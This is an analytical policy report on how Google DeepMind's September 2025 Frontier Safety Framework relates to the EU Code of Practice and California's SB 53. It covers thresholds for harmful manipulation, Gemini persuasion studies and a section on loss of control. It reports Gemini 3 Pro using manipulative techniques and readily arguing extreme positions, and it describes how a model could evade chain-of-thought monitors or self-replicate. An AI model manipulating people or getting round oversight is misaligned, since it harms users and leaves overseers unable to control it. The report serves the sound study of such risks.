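# How far Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework followed EU and Californian rules

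## The September 2025 framework, the EU Code and California's law

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, makes the Gemini models. In May 2024, when no law required it to, it published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for finding dangerous abilities in its most capable ("frontier") models and limiting the harm they could do. By the time version 3.0 came out on 22 September 2025, the European Union's AI Act had begun to bind developers of such models, and a voluntary EU Code of Practice explained how they could comply. California's legislature had also passed a bill on the same subject, SB 53, which the governor signed a week later.

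Version 3.0 covers some of the same risks as the European and Californian texts, and in places it uses the same phrases, but this does not prove that Google took them from those texts. Whether it did depends partly on the order of events, and a few days make a difference. Most of the dates below come from Google DeepMind's own list of versions, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the legislative record in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

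| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0 of the framework |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the EU Code |
| 30 July 2025 | Google announces that it will sign the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 5 September 2025 | California's Assembly amends SB 53 for the last time |
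| 13 September 2025 | SB 53 clears the legislature |
| 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 17 April 2026 | Version 3.1 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

The gaps between versions of the framework were roughly nine months, seven and a half months and seven months. At that pace, Google DeepMind would probably have published a new version in autumn 2025 whatever the EU or California did. The date of version 3.0 is therefore poor evidence of motive, and the rest of the evidence has to come from its content.

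### How a Critical Capability Level works

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), like the previous version, is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes countermeasures. The company sets CCLs by tracing the main ways a model could lead to such harm and identifying the minimum abilities it would need. Version 3.0 has CCLs for three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. It also has CCLs for models that can speed up or automate AI research and, "for illustration only", for misaligned models that might undermine human control.

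A model reaches the cyber CCL, for example, by giving attackers enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Nobody can measure that directly without letting the harm happen, so the company measures a proxy. To use invented numbers, it might give each new model fifty hacking exercises, let the model use the kind of software tools that people would later build around it, and set the alert threshold at twenty solved. The exercises are the early warning evaluation. The threshold is below the point where the company thinks the danger begins because models improve between rounds of testing, and the alert should come before any of them reaches that point.

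A model that solves twenty-three exercises triggers a review, whereas one that solves eight does not. Triggering a review does not yet mean that the model has reached the CCL. Staff, with outside experts if needed, assess how close it is and draw up a response plan. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may consist only of more testing. If it has reached the CCL, the framework recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the stored numbers that would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. For cyber, this is level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Before releasing such a model externally, the company must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that it has reduced the severe risks far enough. A governance body inside Google decides whether the argument is good enough.

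Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published five months before the final EU Code, already contained nearly all of these components: the CCLs, early warning evaluations, alert thresholds, response plans and safety cases. The Code may have influenced version 3.0, but it did not supply the basic design.

### What changed in version 3.0, and Google's reasons

Set beside its predecessor, version 3.0 differs in these main respects:

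- It adds a CCL for harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm. Google marks the level as exploratory.
- A section on misalignment replaces the one on "deceptive alignment", and the CCLs for AI research now cover the danger of losing control of a model as well as the danger of misuse.
- Safety cases become necessary before large deployments inside Google, for models that reach the AI research CCLs.
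- Most of the CCLs have new definitions. Two cyber levels became one, for instance.
- The risk assessment appears step by step, with a summary of the conditions under which the company treats a risk as acceptable.
- Google undertakes to update the framework at least once a year.
- Some things disappeared, among them a sentence allowing for a halt to deployment or development where mitigations fall short, and the names of the internal councils that approve response plans.

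Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the release in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which describes the larger additions but not the deletions. They write that the manipulation CCL "builds on and operationalizes" Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that the update as a whole draws on lessons from applying the earlier versions, on "evolving best practices", and on work with experts in industry, academia and government. For internal deployments, they argue that if a model can accelerate AI research, Google is likely to make it part of the process that produces and deploys other models, so the model could do harm without a public launch.

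They name no law, and neither does Google in version 3.0. But one small edit suggests that Google had requirements in mind, or at least wanted to leave room for them. In version 2.0, the company said it would involve external parties "where appropriate"; in version 3.0, it changed this to "where required or appropriate".

Google's silence about the law is weak evidence either way, because a company gains little by presenting its safety policy as something regulators forced on it. But Google was giving much the same reasons for revising the framework before there was a Code to comply with. Google DeepMind's (2024) announcement of version 1.0 said the company expected the framework to evolve as it learned from using it, understood the risks better and worked with "industry, academia, and government". Version 2.0 ended with a list of future work that included additional risk domains. The stated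 reasons stayed consistent over sixteen months, but they are general enough to fit almost any revision.

### Which rules bound Google, and from when

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Its Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained when the Code appeared that the Act currently presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, and that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already exceeded that number. The provider's four main duties under Article 55 are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article does not specify what a risk threshold should look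 like or whether manipulation counts as a systemic risk.

Independent experts wrote the EU Code in three chapters, of which only the one on safety and security concerns Article 55. Signatories of that chapter must always assess four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and must have a written framework for managing systemic risk. But the Code is not law. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's briefing, quotes the Code's stated purpose as helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". A provider that departs from a measure in the Code does not automatically break the Act, but it must show in another way that it complies.

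Accounts differ on how far signing the Code helps a provider show compliance. CSET described the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would treat adherence to the Code as proof of compliance. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that adherence is not conclusive evidence. The Commission's wording is closer to the law firm's view. It calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance and says that signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act also supports the more cautious reading, because Article 55(2) attaches the presumption to harmonised European standards and lets providers rely on a code of practice until such a standard exists.

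Google signed the Code reluctantly. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, which Euronews (2025) dates to 30 July, the company worried that the Act and the Code would slow European development, and objected in particular to steps that delay approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. Two days later, the Commission listed Google among the first 26 signatories (Kroet, 2025). A reluctant signatory may still comply in full, but one would expect it to do little more than the Code requires.

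The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026. When version 3.0 came out, Google had therefore been under a legal duty for seven weeks, and any possible fine was more than ten months away.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code requires a signatory to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold. The signatory then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. CSET noted that signatories need to publish only summaries, and those only under limited conditions. Google could therefore have met its European commitments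 with a document that the public never saw. The AI Office may hold a fuller text than version 3.0, so the absence of something the Code requires from the public framework doesn't prove that Google failed to comply.

California's SB 53 is a binding statute, but it was still a bill when Google published its framework on 22 September 2025. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and LegiScan's record shows that the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments by 29 to 8 the next day. The bill went to Governor Newsom on 23 September. His signature was not assured, because he had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier and then convened a working group to devise another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed the bill on 29 September, as recorded in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*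 (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, among other things, from 1 January 2026.

Version 3.0 therefore cannot have been compliance with SB 53, but it could have been preparation for it, since the bill's final wording had been public for seventeen days and earlier versions for months.

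### Enforcement up to December 2026

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Google's size, the percentage sets the maximum fine.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. His account suggests that the Code may be less voluntary in practice than it is in name, since the AI Office expects providers to have signed it or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Star's *EU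 questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests of this kind and describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Google may well be one of them.

Public pressure has fallen on two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declared the Act "fully enforced" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it was new for Brussels to raise a recall in connection with actual incidents. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Uuk (2026), in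 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further requests to the two companies in November, about the number of incidents and the changes they had made since. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the European Council to ensure full enforcement, in which evaluations, market removal and fines would follow the Commission's requests. The letter suggests that the Commission had probably not yet gone beyond requests.

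Google published versions 3.0 and 3.1 before these powers took effect, so any influence the law had on the company would have come from the prospect of enforcement and the commitment Google had already signed.

### Telling compliance from coincidence

Three explanations compete for each resemblance between version 3.0 and the rules, and more than one can be true of the same change.

The simplest explanation is that Google revised its framework to comply with the EU Code. Google had signed the Code, which requires a framework with particular contents, and the duties behind it came into force seven weeks before the revision. If so, the changes should be concentrated where the Code's requirements are demanding, and the revised text should adopt the Code's terms.

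Google attributes the change to independent research. It employs people who study manipulation, misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and it had promised to add new risk domains before the Code was final. If this explanation is right, the research should predate the change, and the framework should follow the researchers' concepts where they differ from the regulators'.

The third possibility is that the framework and the Code drew on common sources. Developers had been publishing policies of this type since 2023, and the Code's drafters built on existing work. The opening footnote of version 3.0 refers to British government guidance, to the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and to publications by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Code and company policies are similar enough that METR's *Safety and Security Framework*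 (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, draws on both, primarily on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of existing policies. Shared sources would make the framework and the Code look alike even if neither's drafters had consulted the other text. But they explain little where the Code goes beyond what companies were already doing, and CSET judged that its safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

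Two texts can match in subject (they cover the same risk), in wording (they use the same phrases) or in duty (they promise the same act), and the further a match goes, the better the evidence of legal influence usually is. The Code and version 3.0 both cover reporting danger to the authorities, so they match in subject. They do not match in duty, because the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as short as two days where critical infrastructure is affected, whereas Google writes only that it will "aim to share relevant information" about a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google's passage is also almost word for word the same as in version 2.0, which predates the final Code, so the final Code does not explain the match in subject.

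That last step, one of four tests of motive, checks whether a feature is new since version 2.0. If it is not, the final Code of July 2025 cannot have caused it, but an earlier draft could have. The Code went through three drafts, the first in November 2024, and Google submitted comments during the drafting, so it already knew roughly what the Code would require when it published version 2.0. Google may also have influenced the Code.

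Another test is whether Google's research came first. If Google published a study that defined a risk and tried to measure it well before the rule appeared, independent research could plausibly explain why the framework includes that risk. It would not explain why the finding entered the framework in September 2025 rather than a year earlier or later.

The next question is whether the law requires the change. The Act may require it outright, the Code may specify it as one way of complying with the Act, or neither may call for it. Compliance is a less likely motive if no rule called for the change, or if Google left a requirement unmet in the same part of its framework.

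The remaining test is whether developers without the duty did the same, but a proper control group is hard to find. Meta, the obvious candidate among the large American companies because it refused to sign the Code, is still subject to Article 55 of the Act for its most capable models, as Google is. Refusing freed Meta only from the Code's particular measures. Policies that companies published before the duties existed make a better comparison, because no one could have written them to satisfy a Code that had not yet appeared even in draft.

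## The new threshold for harmful manipulation

The CCL for harmful manipulation looks more like a response to the EU Code than any other change in version 3.0. Version 2.0 already covered two of the Code's four specified risks, CBRN and cyber attacks, and touched on a third, loss of control, but it had nothing on manipulation. Google added manipulation ten weeks after the Commission published the Code, under the same name the Code uses.

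California's SB 53 is unlikely to have prompted Google to add the manipulation threshold, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not list manipulation. Of the two legal texts, only the European one could have done so. The other possible explanation is Google's own research, which predates both texts.

### How the two definitions compare

Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets may be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework sets the critical capability level (CCL) at the point where a model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe harm.

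| Element | EU Code | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Behaviour or beliefs | Beliefs and behaviour |
| Where the high stakes lie | With the person targeted ("high-stakes decision-makers") | In the setting ("identified high stakes contexts") |
| Repeated interaction | A particular concern, but not a condition | Part of the definition |
| Scale | Large populations, unless the target is a high-stakes decision-maker | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
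| Means | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting | "Manipulative capabilities" |
| Hidden influence | A particular concern | No equivalent |
| Interests under threat | Democratic processes and fundamental rights | No equivalent |

The two texts are more alike in wording than in meaning. Both use the term "high-stakes", for example, but in one it describes contexts and in the other decision-makers. A central banker who takes advice from a chatbot would fit both definitions, whereas a saver choosing a pension fund is in a high-stakes context but isn't a high-stakes decision-maker in any ordinary sense.

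The difference over interaction matters more. If someone used a model to write ten thousand posts for a fake grassroots campaign, the Code would easily cover it because the posts target a large population, but Google's threshold fits it poorly because their readers never interact with the model. Google describes the overall risk domain more broadly, as misuse that could cause large-scale harm, but its response depends on the CCL, whose wording suggests conversations with the model.

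The two texts also use "scale" differently. In the Code it mostly describes the audience, while in Google's threshold it describes the harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. A model that slightly shifted the views of millions of people might count under the Code but fall short of the CCL if no severe harm followed.

Shared words are therefore modest evidence of borrowing, and some have an obvious common source. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) follow textbooks on persuasion in defining it as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Anyone writing about manipulation after reading that literature would probably use the words "belief" and "behaviour". The end of Google's definition, about additional expected harm at severe scale, comes from Google's own template, since the CBRN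 and cyber CCLs end the same way.

The domain's name is better evidence. In 2024, Google's researchers wrote about "persuasion and deception" and "persuasive generative AI". By September 2025, the framework had a domain called "harmful manipulation", the same term the Code uses. The Code is the most likely reason Google chose this phrase, though it is common enough that Google could have chosen it independently.

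### Misuse, and what "exploratory" means here

Google's threshold treats manipulation as misuse, which in the framework means threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. The Code's word "enabling" also suggests a human user. But the Code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of systemic risk. If an AI sales assistant learned in training to frighten customers into buying, without anyone asking for it, a signatory would have to consider that tendency under the Code.

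Google also labels the CCL "exploratory", calls research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent", and warns that it may change the level substantially. Even so, Google takes on duties for manipulation in version 3.0. Manipulation is one of the four domains in which it undertakes to develop scenarios and assess its models, and the conditions for accepting a misuse risk also apply to it. A model that reached the manipulation CCL would need a safety case before external release, as would one that reached the cyber CCL. Only the misalignment levels, which Google also calls exploratory, have no such conditions.

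The practical concession is on security, where Google recommends level 2 on RAND's scale for the weights of a model that reaches the manipulation CCL. It argues that the harm would unfold at "lower velocity" and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse, so expensive protection against theft would not justify the harm to innovation. The Code lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, so Google is in effect arguing that manipulation has less of this characteristic.

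The threshold covers nearly the same subject as the Code and shares some of its wording. Google also promises to identify the risk of manipulation, write scenarios for it, and test models against it, which are the first steps the Code sets out.

### Google's research before September 2025

Considerable evidence supports Flynn and colleagues' claim that the new CCL grew out of Google's research. That research began before the first draft of the Code and before version 1.0 of the framework.

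In March 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which reported trial tests on the first Gemini models. The tests covered four areas, namely persuasion and deception, cyber security, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread and sustain itself) and self-reasoning. In the persuasion tests, models chatted with paid participants and tried, for instance, to talk them into giving money to charity or believing a false answer to a question. The researchers found no strongly dangerous abilities in any area, but flagged early warning signs.

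El-Sayed and colleagues' conceptual paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), followed a month later. Its central distinction, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, is between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and succeeds only if those survive scrutiny, whereas manipulation gets around people's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. For example, truthfully telling a customer that a fund charges lower fees is rational persuasion, but falsely telling them that the offer closes tonight is manipulation.

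The paper also distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy, which occurs whether or not the manipulation works. Outcome harm is the result of successful manipulation, such as lost money, injury or damage to democratic institutions. Google's later testing used both distinctions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites the paper as the basis of its threat model for manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, took from it the eight manipulative techniques they looked for.

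Some of the same people worked on this continuously for two years, using the same concepts. A company that only wanted to satisfy a regulator would hardly have needed that work. Google's attention to elections is also weaker evidence of influence from the EU's Code than it appears, because its researchers already had damage to democracy on their list of harms in 2024.

The CCL departs from the research by counting only outcomes, whereas the researchers consider manipulation wrong in itself, even when it fails. Google attributes this choice to the framework's focus on capabilities. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU rules also define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, citing the Act's ban on certain manipulative practices, which is separate from the Code. The framework is therefore closer to the regulators' approach than to that of Google's own researchers. But the CBRN and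 cyber CCLs also count outcomes, so it is more likely that Google reused the form of its existing CCLs than that it followed the EU rules.

### Why version 2.0 had no such threshold

The research explanation does not easily account for the timing. Both 2024 papers appeared before Google published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, and well before version 2.0 in February 2025, yet neither version included a manipulation CCL.

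One defence is that a CCL is of little use without an early warning evaluation, which a list of manipulative techniques does not provide. Google's evaluations for manipulation seem to have taken shape during 2025. Google measures how often a model tries to manipulate by having a chatbot play the user, a method it credits to a paper by Ibrahim and colleagues published in February 2025, the same month as version 2.0. Measuring whether manipulation works required experiments with hundreds of participants and ethical approval. The first results appeared in November 2025, so Google was probably already preparing the experiments when it published version 3.0.

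This is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the question. Phuong and colleagues had already run persuasion tests on people in 2024. And if Google was waiting for the science to mature, it acted before that happened, because in September 2025 it still described the research as nascent and the level as exploratory, much as it could have done in February.

Alternatively, Google may have considered manipulation less urgent than biological weapons or cyber attacks. Its remarks that the harm happens more slowly suggest that it still does. A lower priority would explain why version 2.0 lacked the CCL, but not why Google added it seven months later.

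The Code is a better explanation for the date. A signatory must fully assess every specified risk, including manipulation, before placing a model on the market. It must also confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the framework must describe and justify the criteria by which the company accepts a risk. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and almost certainly had to treat it as a model with systemic risk. If Google had kept version 2.0, it would have launched its flagship model under a framework that omitted one of the four risks it had just agreed to assess.

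Common industry practice, the third competing explanation, explains little of the change. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, so at least one major competitor was moving in the opposite direction.

The most likely explanation combines the other two. Research supplied the concepts and the tests, and without it the CCL would probably have been vaguer. The Code led Google to set a formal threshold for a subject it had studied for more than a year without addressing it in the framework, and it did so when a new model was due. This is an inference from dates, and no public document rules out that Google would have added the CCL in autumn 2025 anyway, once its experiments were ready.

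### The first test: Gemini 3 Pro

Google tested how often Gemini 3 Pro tries to manipulate people (propensity) and whether it changes their minds or actions (efficacy). Because the critical capability level (CCL) concerns misuse, Google relied mainly on efficacy to decide how close the model was to reaching it.

Google recruited 610 participants in the United Kingdom for the efficacy study through the online platform Prolific. In the adversarial condition, 421 people talked to a chatbot that had instructions to win them over to a given position and an optional set of manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Google recorded how strongly each person held an opinion before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

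It reported the results as odds ratios. In a made-up example, if 20 of 100 flashcard readers sign a petition, the odds of signing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33 of 100 people sign after talking to the chatbot, the odds are 33 to 67, or about 0.49. The odds ratio is then about 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot made no difference.

On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed people's beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. The study found no significant difference between the two models. Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL.

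The propensity results were less reassuring, because Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when it was only supposed to help a user reach a decision. Google saw no sign that this made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look into further mitigations.

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro offers limited reassurance. Google defines the CCL relative to a world without generative AI, and two models can be equally persuasive and both dangerous. A sample of this size could also miss a modest difference between them. The assessment therefore depends mainly on the alert threshold, and Google does not explain how large a shift in opinions about a petition would indicate harm on a severe scale. Experts must judge this, as they must to some degree for every CCL, but the gap between what the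 experiment measures and what the CCL describes is especially wide here.

Outside evaluators also gave the model about 75,000 prompts, on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This testing is closer to the Code than the CCL's wording is, because the Code names democratic processes, which the CCL does not, and requires signatories, with some exceptions, to have qualified outsiders evaluate each systemic risk. In describing its external testing, Google says that it checked for deficiencies in its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and its use in a report on one model suggests that Google wrote up the results with European readers in mind.

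### Nine larger studies

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues described the method in detail and extended it to nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Google DeepMind (2026) described the work as simulating misuse "in high-stakes environments", which is close to the CCL's wording.

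All participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had the hidden goal of moving them towards a particular view. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques (explicit steering). For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent information (non-explicit steering). Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it.

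The actions involved small stakes that appeared real. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus of £3, or its local equivalent, to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a real bonus on their strategy. In health, they could exchange their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

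| Domain | Where the model outdid the cards | Effect of telling it to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changing beliefs, and willingness to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | Changing beliefs, and staking the bonus | Strengthened existing beliefs more often |
| Health | Reversing beliefs, but only with explicit steering | Reversed beliefs more often |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. When not instructed to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about supplements. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical subjects may have made it dull and repetitive, which is how participants rated it. They also note that the health cards, which were written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive, so part of the difference may come from a stronger baseline.

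More frequent manipulation did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of its responses contained at least one manipulative technique under explicit steering, compared with 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering, but it changed minds about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone.

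This finding supports Google's decision to judge Gemini 3 Pro against the threshold mainly by its effect on people, since counting manipulative techniques would be a poor guide to that effect. But it also means a model can be persuasive without doing much that the researchers would call manipulation. They acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", because it records every change of mind, whatever the cause. Google therefore tests for something closer to the Code's definition, which includes persuasion as such, than to the narrower concept in its own research.

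Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed significant differences, while most of those between Britain and the United States did not. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one place may not hold in another. The test that Google used to clear Gemini 3 Pro had only British participants, which is a reason for some caution about that clearance, since the product is sold around the world. The limitation also matters for the EU Code, because none of the nine studies took place in the European Union.

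The paper acknowledges other limits. The studies caused participants no real harm, because doing so would have been unethical. They covered only text conversations between one person and one model, so they reveal little about the manipulation of whole societies. They also left out the use of a model to produce material for influence campaigns, which fits badly under the CCL's wording and may be the case that European regulators worry about most.

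### A model that agrees to persuade

Neither the threshold nor Google's main test depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests. An outside study of refusals, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), produced much less flattering results for Google. The researchers asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, and the researchers needed no tricks to get past its safeguards.

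This result does not contradict Google's finding that the model is below the CCL, because Kowal and colleagues measured whether a model makes the attempt, while Google measured whether attempts succeed. It is harder to reconcile with the low rate of harmful responses that Google's external evaluators reported, although the two groups used different prompts and may have judged responses by different standards.

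The result shows how much depends on where Google sets the threshold. Under version 3.0, the severe risk from a model that has not reached a CCL is acceptable, so the framework did not require Google to show that Gemini 3 Pro would refuse such requests. Google's other safety policies may require it. If the model had reached the CCL, how often it refused would have become central, because refusal rates are among the evidence a safety case can use.

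### The threshold since April 2026

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 three weeks after announcing the nine studies. It kept the definition of the manipulation CCL word for word and still called it exploratory. It raised the recommended security to a new "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but it did the same for the CBRN and cyber CCLs, so the change was not specific to manipulation. If new findings were driving the definition, one might have expected studies with more than ten thousand participants to change it. Three weeks is a short time, though, and Google may have settled the text before the paper came out.

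The revision also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for CBRN and one for misalignment, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model's CBRN abilities against both a CCL and a TCL. Manipulation has no TCL, although Google says it may add others as its threat modelling develops. Manipulation seems well suited to one because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. With a single threshold set at severe harm, Google is likely to detect that late.

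The Code names harmful manipulation as a risk but does not say how much is too much. Signatories could work towards a shared answer in the Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says they set up, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. Google made some choices largely on its own, such as testing against flashcards rather than human persuaders and recruiting in Britain rather than in the EU. The Taskforce would need to discuss choices like these before anyone could compare companies' results on manipulation.

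## Loss of control and the misalignment section

Loss of control is another of the Code's four specified risks but, unlike manipulation, it was in the framework before September 2025. Version 2.0 had a section on models that undermine human control, and Google had raised the subject in version 1.0. This section examines how Google changed its treatment of the risk in version 3.0, and whether the changes brought the framework closer to the Code.

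California's SB 53 could also have had some influence here. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, note that SB 53 and the Code both address loss of control and place obligations on developers. The Code is still the more likely influence, because Google had signed it and SB 53 was not yet law.

### Autonomy as a kind of misuse

In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind gave autonomy its own risk domain with a single critical capability level (CCL). A model would reach it once it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. For example, a model would qualify if it could earn money from freelance programming, rent servers with it and install a copy of itself on them.

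Google classed this as misuse, although it sounds like loss of control and the Code lists self-replication among the causes of that risk. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that the main aim for autonomy, as for biological and cyber threats, was to assess how far threat actors could use a model to do harm. The framework would complement separate alignment research, which dealt with training models to act in accordance with human values.

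Google acknowledged the gap, listing "Misaligned AI" (systems that act adversarially against humans) under future work. It suggested that protecting against such systems might require new evaluations and control measures. It published this six months before the first draft of the Code.

### The two instrumental reasoning levels

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy domain and added a section on "deceptive alignment", its term for the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". It took no position on how likely this was. It called the approach "industry leading" in its announcement of that version, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

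The section has two CCLs for instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would serve a goal. Any useful planning system needs this skill, but it becomes dangerous if a model works out that evading its overseers would serve the goal. Google therefore tied both CCLs to two narrower abilities: situational awareness, which is working out and using relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth, which is getting around basic oversight.

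A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches Level 2 when Google cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

Suppose Google uses a model to maintain the software that trains other models. At Level 1, the model might be able to work out which of its edits the engineers check and make a harmful one that they would miss. But it would have to plan this in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and an automated monitor reading that text could detect the plan. At Level 2, the model could do this without writing anything the monitor would catch. Both levels describe what a model is able to do, whatever its inclinations, so even a perfectly obedient model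 could reach Level 2.

Google linked the levels to two arguments a developer might make in a safety case. Below Level 1, the developer can argue that the model is incapable of substantially undermining human control. Above it, the developer has to argue that monitoring would catch the model if it tried, and support this with a "control evaluation", in which testers get a model to attempt something harmful and see whether the safeguards stop it. The model reaches Level 2 once the monitoring can no longer pass such a test. Google proposed only further research for that level.

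### What Google changed in September 2025

The definitions of the two levels are almost identical in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Most of the changes are in the text around them.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Deceptive Alignment" | "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)" |
| The danger | Systems that purposefully undermine human control | Agents that may be misaligned and become difficult to control |
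| Status of the section | Exploratory | Exploratory and "illustrative only" |
| Monitoring at Level 1 | "An effective mitigation", for high-stakes deployments | "One possible mitigation", which "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments |
| Safety cases for this risk | Developers "should" write them | None in this section |
| Conditions for accepting the risk | None stated | Google explicitly sets none |

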